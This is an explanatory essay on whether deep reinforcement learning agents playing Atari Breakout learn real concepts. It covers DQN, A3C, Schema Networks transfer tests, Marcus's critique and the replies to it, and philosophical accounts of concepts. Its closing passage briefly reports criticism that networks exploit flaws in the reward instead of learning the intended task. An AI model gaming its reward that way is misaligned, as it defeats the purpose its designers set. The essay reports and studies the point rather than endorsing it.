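# Robustness of learned concepts to minor perturbations in deep reinforcement learning

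## How a game-playing agent learns, and what was claimed for it

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The trained program, called the agent, observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Video games became the usual testing ground in the 2010s because a game supplies a screen to observe, a handful of actions and a score that can serve as the reward. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that deep RL had reached superhuman scores in all the standard Atari games by 2020.

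Such agents often do badly after a perturbation, a small, deliberate change made to the game after training, such as placing the paddle in Breakout a few pixels higher. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) took these failures to show that the agents had never learned concepts like "wall" or "paddle". Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what the training rewards, and Breakout is simple enough to illustrate this.

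### Breakout as a decision problem

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks. A brick disappears when the ball hits it, and the player scores. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write as a tuple of four elements:

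$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state of Breakout includes the position of the paddle, the position and velocity of the ball, and the bricks still standing.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: move left, move right, serve the ball, do nothing.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the game passes to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
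- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step, which in Breakout means the points just scored.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action settle these probabilities, so that knowing the earlier history would add nothing.

A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. A good policy collects a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

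$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and many authors list it as a fifth element of the tuple. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. When the ball is dropping to the left of the paddle, "left" has a high action value and "right" has a low one.

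This formalism has no term for objects. The ball and the paddle appear in the list of states above only because a person wrote the list. The agents in this dispute receive pixels, and whether anything inside them corresponds to a paddle depends entirely on training.

### DQN: learning what each action is worth

The deep Q-network (DQN) made the field famous. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2015), described the full version and reported results on 49 games.

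The network takes in an image and puts out one number per action, its estimate of that action's value. Before the image reaches the network, the program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, since a single still does not show which way the ball is moving. Three convolutional layers then scan the stack with small filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units combines the results, and the output layer produces the estimates. Training repeats a short loop:

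1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random. At the start $\varepsilon$ is 1, so the first games are pure flailing. It falls to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. The program stores what happened (the images before and after, the action and the reward) in a replay memory that holds the latest million frames.
3. It draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target for each, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$.
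4. It adjusts the network's weights so that the estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$.

The target $y$ comes from the Bellman equation, in which an action's value under the best policy equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Early in training, the reward is the only real information in $y$. Over many updates, that information spreads back to earlier states. States where the ball is about to strike a brick gain a high value first, followed by states where the ball is rising from the paddle, and then states where the paddle is moving to meet the ball.

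Two techniques keep the procedure stable. Successive frames closely resemble each other, so the program trains on random draws from the replay memory rather than on frames in sequence. The $\hat{Q}$ in the target is an older copy of the network, which the program updates only at intervals, because otherwise every adjustment to the network would also shift the target. Mnih and colleagues also clipped all positive rewards to 1, so a seven-point brick counted the same as a one-point brick during training.

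A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image, and Mnih and colleagues say this design builds in robustness to changes of viewpoint or scale. But the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so when the paddle sits higher than it ever did in training, its signal passes through weights that training adjusted for other things. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that the agent will treat the raised paddle as the same object, though training might still teach it to.

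### Actor-critic methods: learning the policy itself

DQN has a policy only indirectly, by picking whichever action scores highest. Actor-critic methods train the policy directly, using an "actor" that gives a probability for each action and a "critic" that estimates the value of the current state. Both can share one network. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used a network whose final layer had one output for each of the game's actions and one for the value.

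After a short stretch of play, the algorithm compares the return the agent is now on course for with the critic's earlier estimate. The difference is the advantage, $A(s,a)$. The update then moves the actor's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less probable if it turned out worse. The critic, meanwhile, learns to predict returns more accurately. Suppose the agent moves left, meets a ball that the critic had expected it to miss, and knocks out a brick. Moving left on that kind of screen becomes more likely.

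Four of these methods recur in the experiments on modified games. They differ mostly in how they gather experience and how much each update can change the agent.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which runs many copies of the game in parallel. Each copy has its own learner, and all the learners update a shared set of weights. Because the copies are at different points in the game, they supply the variety that DQN gets from its replay memory. A3C can run on one ordinary multi-core processor. A2C, the synchronous version, waits for every copy to finish its stretch of play and then makes one joint update.

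PPO (proximal policy optimization) discourages updates that change the policy too much at once. It tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains how clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. IMPALA, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a distributed actor-critic agent, runs the game on many machines that send their experience to a central learner. The learner corrects for the slightly outdated policy that produced this experience.

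These methods and DQN all learn from the score alone. None of their updates includes a term for whether the network represents the ball as a ball. If some other pattern of pixels predicts the reward equally well throughout training, a network that relies on that pattern will score just as highly.

### Training and testing on the same game

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a platform released in 2013 that lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games through an emulator. The games are good tests because they are varied and hard for people, and because the companies that designed them weren't trying to favor any researcher's method.

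Machado and colleagues call 200 million frames of training, or about 38 days of continuous play, "fairly standard". (The DQN paper gives 50 million for the same 38 days because it counts only the frames on which the agent chooses an action, which are one in four.) The professional games tester who set the human reference scores for DQN had about two hours of practice per game.

After training, the agent is tested on the same game. Mnih and colleagues had each agent play its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, and varied the start by making the agent wait for a random number of frames. They note that they evaluated on unmodified games. A decade later, Blüml and colleagues still describe training and evaluation in identical environments as typical of the field's benchmarks, and complain that researchers rarely check whether an agent can cope with different ones.

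A program called the Brute showed how little a score can mean under these conditions. The original ALE contained no randomness, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. The Brute exploited this by searching for a good sequence of actions and repeating it, without interpreting the screen. In a 2015 comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

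Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without this change. On Space Invaders, the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 without sticky actions to 148 with them, while DQN's went from 673 to 687. On Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, and DQN's from 3,501 to 3,123.

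DQN therefore responds to what is on the screen rather than replaying a memorised sequence of button presses, and it does so well enough to recover when an action misfires. But sticky actions disturb only the timing, and DQN had trained with them. The colours, layout and rules of each game stayed the same. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across different environments, and the usual Atari protocol measures only the first. In Breakout, for example, an arrangement of bricks the agent has never seen is a new state of the same environment.

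### What was claimed in 2015

The *Nature* paper's results were striking for their time. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with people, Mnih and colleagues put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and the professional tester is 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

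DQN exceeded 75%, the level the paper counts as broadly human, on 29 of the 49 games. Its third-highest result was on Breakout, where it scored well above the human tester. The team used the same architecture, algorithm and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch for each. The learning method was therefore general, though no single trained agent played all 49 games.

The paper opens with a more ambitious standard, that agents in situations of real-world complexity must form efficient representations of what they sense and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations". It later says that deep networks had made it possible to learn "concepts such as object categories" from raw sensory data. The second remark is about deep learning in general, and neither is a claim that DQN would still play well in a modified Breakout. But a reader could easily conclude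 that the agent had learned something like the concept of a ball.

The paper's direct evidence on generalisation is narrower. Its authors fed the Space Invaders network screens from its own games and from a person's, and found that its internal representations of the two had a similar structure. They concluded that what the network had learned carried over to play other than its own. The paper tests only this kind of generalisation, to new states of an unmodified game.

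In Breakout, DQN learns after enough training to send the ball repeatedly at one side of the wall until it opens a gap. The ball then slips through and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, clearing bricks without further use of the paddle. The *Nature* paper describes this as discovering "a relatively long-term strategy". It also reports the network's value estimates, which rise from about 17 while the agent is clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the ball breaks through, and to above 23 afterwards. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's account for the general public, called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted".

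A caption on a widely shared video went further. As Marcus quotes it, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that digging a tunnel through the wall is the most effective way to beat the game. The caption most likely comes from a video that a researcher at TU Wien made with DeepMind's published code and posted in *Fun with DeepMind's Deep Q-learning* (2015), rather than from DeepMind itself. Saying that an agent learned a tunnelling strategy can simply describe its behaviour, but saying that it "realizes" something credits it with an insight about walls and what lies behind them. The stronger reading caught on, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) counts the tunnel among the most high-profile cases of explaining an agent's behaviour through human concepts.

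In the original game, it is hard to tell from a high score whether the agent has concepts such as ball, paddle and wall, or only a mapping that works where it was trained. An agent that represents the wall as a barrier with a space behind it would dig the tunnel, and its value estimates would rise as the gap opened. The value estimates of a network that had only linked familiar arrangements of pixels to joystick movements would also rise, because in training those arrangements were followed by many points in quick succession.

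## The argument from Breakout and the experiment behind it

Play in the original game cannot show whether an agent has a concept of a wall, so Marcus turned to transfer tests, which put a trained agent in scenarios slightly different from those it trained on. An agent that has this concept should be able to handle a wall in a new place.

### The argument in steps

The argument takes up about a page of *Deep Learning*, where it supports one of ten concerns about the technique. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

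1. *Premise.* An agent with a robust concept of a paddle or a wall would keep playing well after a minor change to the game, such as a higher paddle.
2. *Premise.* Deep RL agents play badly after such changes.
3. *Conclusion from 1 and 2.* Deep RL agents have no robust concept of a paddle or a wall.
4. *Premise.* An agent that plays the original game well without these concepts must have learned something narrower, which ties particular screens to the actions that paid off there.
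5. *Conclusion from 3 and 4.* Deep RL agents have learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". To say that they know about walls is an overattribution, the comparative psychologist's term for reading too rich a mind into an animal's behaviour.

Step 3 follows from the first two, so an objector has to dispute premise 1, 2 or 4. Premise 1 is false if something other than a missing concept can cause the drop. The changed game might be harder, or the agent might detect the paddle's position but be unable to steer from that height. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and an objector can question how well the agents had learned the original game and whether the fault lies in the method or in training on a single layout. Premise 4 leaves out intermediate cases, such as a network that represents the paddle correctly over a range of positions but incorrectly outside it.

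Premise 1 is close to true by definition because it is about robust concepts, and a concept that did not survive minor changes would not be robust. But Marcus also concludes that it is misleading to credit deep RL with concepts like wall or paddle at all. This requires the stronger premise that *any* concept of a paddle would survive the change, and he gives no separate argument for it.

Marcus's confidence in premise 4 comes from an older argument about neural networks in general, which he first made in 1998. He argues that networks interpolate well between their training examples but do badly beyond them. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates this with a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so they end in 0. The network correctly copies 1110, which was not in its training data, but it typically turns 0011 into 0010 and 1111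 into 1110. It keeps producing the final 0 of its training examples, whereas a person infers the rule "copy the input" after seeing a few.

A raised paddle is a similar case because it lights up pixels that never held a paddle in training. The analogy is imperfect because the Atari agents have convolutional layers and the copying network does not. Only an experiment can show whether those layers are enough for an agent to handle the raised paddle.

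The experiment Marcus relied on came from Vicarious, an AI start-up that is now part of Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company. Marcus added that his own start-up, Geometric Intelligence, had found similar results in a slalom game, but he gave no figures.

### How Schema Networks learn and plan

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) presents an alternative to deep RL, with A3C as the main baseline. The alternative matters to the argument because if one learning system copes with a raised paddle, the change cannot have made the game impossibly hard.

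A Schema Network takes a list of entities as input instead of an image. Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system has already found and tracked these entities. In their Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object is an entity with 53 yes-or-no attributes that show which part of which kind of object it is. Of these attributes, 21 are for parts of bricks, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball.

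A schema is a small cause-and-effect rule. It predicts that an attribute will hold at the next step, or that a reward will arrive, if certain attributes hold now and, in some schemas, the player takes a certain action. For example, a schema might predict that the paddle will move left if the player presses "left" and the space to its left is empty. A schema makes its prediction only when all its conditions hold, but several schemas can predict the same event, and any one of them is enough. An object stays where it is unless some schema predicts that it will move.

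To learn these rules, the program records the attributes of each entity and of its neighbours within a fixed radius, at every time step. These records form the rows of a binary matrix $X$. A vector $y$ holds, for each row, whether a given event happened next. The schemas are the columns of another binary matrix, $W$, in which a 1 marks a condition that the schema requires. The prediction is then

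$$y = f_W(X) = \overline{\overline{X}\,W}\;\vec{1}$$

where the bar means "not" and addition means "or". Reading from the inside, $\overline{X}$ marks the conditions that are absent, and $\overline{X}W$ marks the schemas that lack something they require. Negating that leaves the schemas whose conditions all hold, and multiplying by the vector of ones checks whether there is at least one. Learning means finding the $W$ that minimises

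$$\frac{1}{D}\,\lvert y - f_W(X)\rvert_1 + C\,\lvert W\rvert_1$$

The first term is the share of wrong predictions over the $D$ rows. The second counts the conditions in all the rules, so that $C$ sets how strongly the program prefers simple ones. An exact solution is out of reach except in very small environments, and the program therefore builds its rules one at a time:

1. It collects the cases in which the event happened and no existing schema predicted it.
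2. It uses linear programming to find a schema that covers many of these cases without a single false alarm.
3. It strips out every condition the schema can do without.
4. It repeats the process until it reaches a set number of schemas.

The planner first runs the rules forward to find rewards that look reachable within a fixed number of steps. It picks the soonest one and searches backwards through the rules for actions that lead to it, moving on to another reward if the search fails. It then tries to avoid as many of the predicted penalties as it can while still reaching that reward. The agent acts, then plans again. Since the system never learns a policy, it can plan for a new layout without further learning.

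The designers had also built part of the answer to the paddle question into the system. A schema refers only to an entity and its neighbours, and the program applies it as a template at every position on the screen. The system had to learn from data that paddles deflect balls, but the design already made that rule apply at any height.

### The variants and the scores

Kansky and colleagues reasoned that a system which had learned how Breakout works from one version could, in theory, play other versions perfectly by planning. They built five:

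- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** a hit on any brick destroys a whole group, which reappears at a random position.
- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in play.
- **Half negative bricks:** bricks that cost a point fill one half of the wall, and bricks that earn a point fill the other.

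For the first four, the team trained A3C on 200,000 frames of its standard Breakout and the Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout. It then tested both zero-shot, meaning on the changed game without further training. For the half-negative test, both systems trained on 200,000 frames of a separate game. In that game, bricks of six colours earned a point, while bricks of two other colours carried a one-point penalty, and the penalty bricks appeared at random places.

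A3C was tested with two kinds of input. The first was only the colour image. The second added 34 image layers, four labelling pixels by type of shape and 30 marking the parts of the paddle, to give A3C the same information as the model it was compared with. The table gives the average score per episode with its spread. Scores can be negative because this version of the game deducts points for a lost ball.

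| Variant | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
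| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The Schema Networks scored highest in every comparison. They scored slightly more with the raised paddle than on the standard game, perhaps because a higher paddle shortens the ball's round trip and allows more hits in the 2,500 frames of an episode. This is the paper's best evidence that the offset paddle is a fair test, since the change did not make points harder to get for a player that could plan.

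The team also tried Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C for transferring between tasks. It freezes the network trained on the old task and connects a fresh copy to it, which then trains on the new task. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, the Progressive Network needed substantial further training to play with the middle wall, while the Schema Networks needed none.

### How far the scores support premise 2

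Premise 2 is about a failure after a change, and measuring that failure requires the agent's base performance, which is its score in the unmodified game. The paper doesn't report this score for A3C. Its table lists "N/A" for standard Breakout, on the grounds that A3C trained on that version and so could not have a zero-shot score there. Without the base score, readers can't calculate the performance change, which is the score in the modified game relative to base performance. A3C's score of 11.10 with a raised paddle would be a collapse if its base performance were 40, but only a mild decline if it were 15.

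A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million in the usual Atari protocol. DQN would still have been choosing most of its actions at random after that many. The comparison is rough, because Vicarious wrote its own version of Breakout, which may have been quicker to learn. Kansky and colleagues also say that both systems trained "to convergence" on the half-negative training game, with the same number of frames. So A3C had probably learned to play, but how well is unclear.

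The A3C figures average the best two of five training runs, whereas the Schema Network figures average all five. This choice favours A3C, so it can't explain why A3C lost. It suggests that A3C's training was erratic, and Kansky and colleagues say that A3C did not converge as reliably as their system.

The number behind the famous example, 0.60 with a spread of 20.05, is odd. An agent that simply could not play with a raised paddle would be expected to do badly nearly every time. A spread of 20 around an average near zero means that some results were far above zero and others far below. Kansky and colleagues do not say whether the spread covers episodes or training runs. If it covers episodes, the agent sometimes played quite well with the raised paddle. If it covers runs, one of the two trained agents may have coped while the other failed. Neither reading fits an agent with no grasp whatever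 of the new situation, though both fit an unreliable one. (Two of the spreads in the table, 17.44 and 5.02, also recur to the second decimal place in different cells, which may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

Kansky and colleagues state that their system beat the better A3C score by more than one standard deviation in each of the first four variants. This is correct, though only barely in juggling, where the gap is 17.41 and A3C's standard deviation is 17.39. On half negative bricks the gap is 4.22, less than either system's standard deviation. They read A3C's near-zero score there as a sign that it had not learned which colours cause which rewards. An agent that had learned this but could not aim the ball at one side of the screen would also score near zero.

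A3C's scores with object labels suggest that the agent doesn't fail only because it cannot pick out the objects. Labels raised its score with the offset paddle and in juggling, but made almost no difference on random target and slightly lowered the score with the middle wall. Even with labels, it scored below the Schema Networks in all five variants. But A3C received the labels as extra image layers, so a paddle at a new height still produced a pattern that the network had never seen. The labels identified the paddle's pixels without supplying the rule that a paddle works the same way everywhere, which was built into the Schema Networks.

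The Schema Networks' own scores also show why premise 1 needs care. On random target they averaged 21.38, about 40% below their score on standard Breakout. The schemas were the same, but the number of points available and the difficulty of reaching them had changed, so the drop doesn't show that the system had lost its concept of a ball or a brick. A lower score after a change is evidence of a missing concept only once such explanations are ruled out. For A3C's lower score with the raised paddle, the Schema Networks' 41.42 on the same variant largely rules them out.

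The paper also reports no human scores. Its claim that people have no trouble with these variants is plausible but rests on common sense. Later, larger studies tested people and agents on the same modified games.

### Vicarious's account and its Space Invaders test

Vicarious made its case more boldly on its website. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) has a section headed "Deep RL wins the game but misses the point". It credits the A3C agent with "expert scores" on the original Breakout, again without a number, and describes this kind of behaviour as a set of stimulus-response mappings that depend on brittle cues. In the research paper, Kansky and colleagues conclude that object labels as input can improve both the training and the generalisation of systems like A3C, but the website calls the improvement in generalisation minor.

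A second experiment, on Vicarious's own version of Space Invaders, is more useful because for this game the table includes base performance and the score of a random policy. The highest possible score in the original game was 50.

| Version | A3C | Schema Networks | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 ± 11.6 | 46.5 ± 6.0 | −8.65 ± 12.2 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 ± 17.6 | 45.4 ± 8.8 | −9.19 ± 12.8 |
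| Two aliens | 6.06 ± 9.7 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 0.58 ± 13.2 |
| One alien | 6.94 ± 6.5 | 9.7 ± 4.2 | 7.45 ± 6.5 |

Raising the bunkers, the shields that the player hides behind, is the closest counterpart to raising the paddle. A3C lost 22% of its score but remained more than 40 points above random play. This is a weakness, since the Schema Networks lost almost nothing, but it is much milder than the Breakout result. With one alien, A3C did no better than the random policy, but the Schema Networks beat it by only about two points, so this version hardly separates good players from bad ones. Both systems' scores fell from the forties to about ten when most of the aliens were removed, mainly because so few targets were left.

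Vicarious acknowledges that Schema Networks needed the entities extracted in advance and that learning efficiently when actions have random effects was still a research problem. In the Breakout experiments, the learning algorithm could not handle contradictory data, where the same situation leads to different outcomes, so the team removed such cases beforehand. Sticky actions, which DQN had coped with, would produce many such cases. DQN and Schema Networks were each robust to a change that their design or training had prepared them for.

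### The replies, 2018 to 2020

Marcus's article appeared on 2 January 2018 and drew replies within days. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, began his reply with a tweet quoted in The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works* (2018). He complained that Marcus barely discussed successes such as machine translation and played down ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, but neither criticism addresses the Breakout evidence.

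His main objection does bear on it, at least indirectly. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Dietterich wrote that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", and gave the example of a translation system that reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the translation. Applied to Breakout, this challenges premise 4, because a network that maps pixels to joystick movements may form an internal representation of the paddle, which would be more than a list of contingencies.

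But Marcus had already granted that deep networks generate their own intermediate representations. He disputed whether these are good enough to count as concepts, and his evidence was the failed transfer. Even if A3C did represent the paddle, Dietterich's reply does not explain why it played so badly when the paddle was moved.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, said Dietterich was "exactly right" and that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. He also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled. This criticism has no bearing on Breakout, where A3C learned from reward without labelled examples.

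He renewed that charge in November 2018, telling Marcus to stop criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. The charge is partly true, but it does not answer the criticism of A3C, because a critic can be right about a failure without having a remedy for it. As Synced noted, Marcus's article did list directions for research, including unsupervised learning, symbol manipulation and ideas from developmental psychology, but these were not working algorithms. For Breakout, however, Marcus had pointed to a working algorithm, Schema Networks, in a footnote. He conceded there that Schema Networks apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's system, which used one method for dozens of games.

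Marcus answered his critics in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He denied wanting to abandon deep learning, which he considers a good tool for perception. He proposed a hybrid that adds symbol manipulation, meaning operations on variables that can take any value, like $x$ in algebra. A system that had learned "the output is $x$, whatever $x$ is" would copy odd numbers as easily as even ones. Dietterich had pointed out that the scope of deep learning was still an open question. Marcus agreed that no one had formally proved any limits, but argued that the evidence for some was strong, citing poor language comprehension and vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a network.

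The essay includes an exchange about a perturbation, though it does not mention Breakout. Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others had shown that image classifiers misclassify familiar objects in unusual poses, for instance taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. By Marcus's account, LeCun likened these images to Picasso paintings. This kind of reply disputes premise 1 by denying that the change was minor. That denial would be much harder to defend for a paddle a few pixels higher, and neither LeCun nor Dietterich tried to defend it in these exchanges.

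In 2019 the quarrel widened into one between two camps, which *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* calls "symbolists" and "connectionists". The year ended with a civil debate between Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Two months later, Marcus returned to Breakout in *The Next Decade in AI* with a broader claim, that DQN almost entirely lacks explicit "cognitive models", meaning internal records of the things in a situation, their properties and how they change over time. He writes that DQN had no direct representation of where the paddle is or how fast the ball is moving. As evidence he cites the experiment by Kansky and colleagues, who tested A3C, not DQN. Both agents are model-free, meaning that they learn what to do without learning to predict what the game will do next, so extending the result to DQN is reasonable, but it is still an inference.

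In a footnote, Marcus addresses the objection closest to Dietterich's. He writes that "hair-splitters" might point to internal states of such systems that correlate to some degree with a model of the game. He replies that the systems' limited ability to transfer undermines any strong claim of this sort. The whole argument then depends on premise 1, since the failed transfer is supposed to outweigh whatever researchers might find inside the network. Marcus is more cautious about the failure itself in the main text, where he says that after minor changes model-free systems "often" cannot compensate and frequently need considerable retraining.

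A month later, in a public discussion printed in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020), Marcus dropped the qualifications. He said that Vicarious had moved the paddle a few pixels and "the whole thing fell apart", because the system had no concept of a paddle, a ball or a set of bricks. He described the system as the one DeepMind had made popular, which had learned to play Breakout at a superhuman level. But Vicarious tested its own A3C agent, trained on its own version of the game, and did not publish the agent's base score.

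Danny Lange, head of AI at the game-software company Unity, replied that deep learning "learns the concept, it learns the features" without engineers having to put the knowledge in. This contradicts step 3 but doesn't explain the experiment. He came closer to an explanation when he said that deep learning had so far had only limited training data and computing power. If that is the problem, training the agents in premise 2 on many versions of Breakout, instead of just one, might remove the failure.

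## What it takes to have a concept

Whether Lange or Marcus was right depends on what it takes to have a concept. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about this, and on some of their accounts, failing when the paddle is raised is much stronger evidence that an agent lacks a concept than on others.

The encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes three views of what a concept is: an ability, a mental representation, or an abstract object (roughly the meaning of a word). The third view still needs an account of what it takes to grasp a meaning, so we have to judge an agent by what it can do and what happens inside it. Many philosophers add that concepts must combine freely with one another.

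### Three accounts

If concepts are abilities, having the concept of a cat might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. In Breakout, having the concept of a paddle might likewise amount to picking out the paddle and using it properly wherever it appears. On this account, failing with a raised paddle is part of lacking the concept, not just a symptom of it. But abilities have limits. Someone who can't swim in a storm may still be able to swim, and the account doesn't specify how many paddle heights an agent must cope with. Margolis and Laurence report that critics also find it hard to explain, on this account, how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

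One proposed requirement for having a concept is being able to recombine it freely with other concepts. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a concept. He called this the "generality constraint". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described a related property, "systematicity", using the example that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts consist of reusable parts, and argued that the neural networks of the time did not guarantee systematicity.

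The raised paddle is an unusually good test of recombination. During training, the ball passes through nearly every height on the screen. If an agent represents the ball's height and the paddle's identity with reusable parts, it already has the parts it needs to represent a paddle at a new height. The account therefore predicts that an agent with these concepts will immediately represent the raised paddle correctly. It does not predict that the agent will hit the ball, because that also requires steering the paddle.

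Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a small learning problem that shows how useful reusable parts are. The agent receives one of 27 objects, identified only by a number. It picks one of six experiments, such as hanging the object from a spring, and earns a reward if it correctly predicts which of three results will follow. Each object has a mass, a size and an electric charge, which the agent never sees. Each of these properties determines the results of two experiments.

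An agent could get a perfect score by memorising the answers for all 162 pairs of object and experiment. But an agent that has discovered the hidden variable we call mass can also use how an object behaves when struck to predict its spring reading without having tried it. Ried and colleagues found that agents with such identifiable variables did noticeably better on new cases. On the familiar pairs, scores alone might not distinguish them from agents that had memorised the answers.

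The third account requires an internal state that stands for the paddle and causes the right behaviour because it stands for the paddle. This account follows from the view that concepts are mental representations, which Margolis and Laurence call the default position in cognitive science. The causal condition matters because a state could track the paddle without affecting the joystick. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does.

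On this account, an agent that scores poorly with the raised paddle may still have the concept, because its internal state may track the paddle at the new height while a later part of the network fails. If the internal state doesn't track the paddle there, the concept doesn't extend to that height. Telling these cases apart requires examining the network.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a difficulty for this account. It can make sense to say that a chess program "thinks" it should get its queen out early, even if nothing in the program represents that rule. Similarly, an agent might handle paddles at every height without any single state that stands for the paddle. Under this account, the agent would lack the concept of a paddle even though it never fails.

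A network could also learn something between a concept and a list of screens and joystick movements. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes the philosopher Florian Boge's proposal that networks learn "functional concept proxies", which function as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A state that tracks the paddle only near the bottom of the screen would fit this description.

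### Overattribution and the opposite error

Marcus took the charge of overattribution from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. Researchers in that field have long relied on Morgan's canon, a rule named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, which forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it fairly. According to Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the "lower" processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning. Experimenters therefore try to devise situations that an animal could not handle with these processes alone.

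By this rule, the caption's claim that DQN "realizes" the value of a tunnel was too strong, and raising the paddle is the kind of follow-up test the canon calls for. But the canon is about how to interpret success. It rules out inferring a concept from the tunnel, but doesn't cover whether a failure shows that the agent lacks the concept.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a current form of overattribution, the "ascription fallacy". The fallacy is to credit a machine with the competence that explains human behaviour merely because the machine produces the same results. The paper criticises this reasoning in the case of Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments.

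The opposite error is to deny a capacity too readily. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human, or holding machines to standards that people would not meet either. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for one version of this error, measuring other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability. In some studies, for instance, researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then treated the results as comparable.

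Buckner uses this idea to answer several criticisms of deep learning by Marcus and others, including that networks exploit flaws in the reward instead of learning the intended task. Buckner replies that people do this too. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points, but nobody concludes from this that they misunderstood the game.

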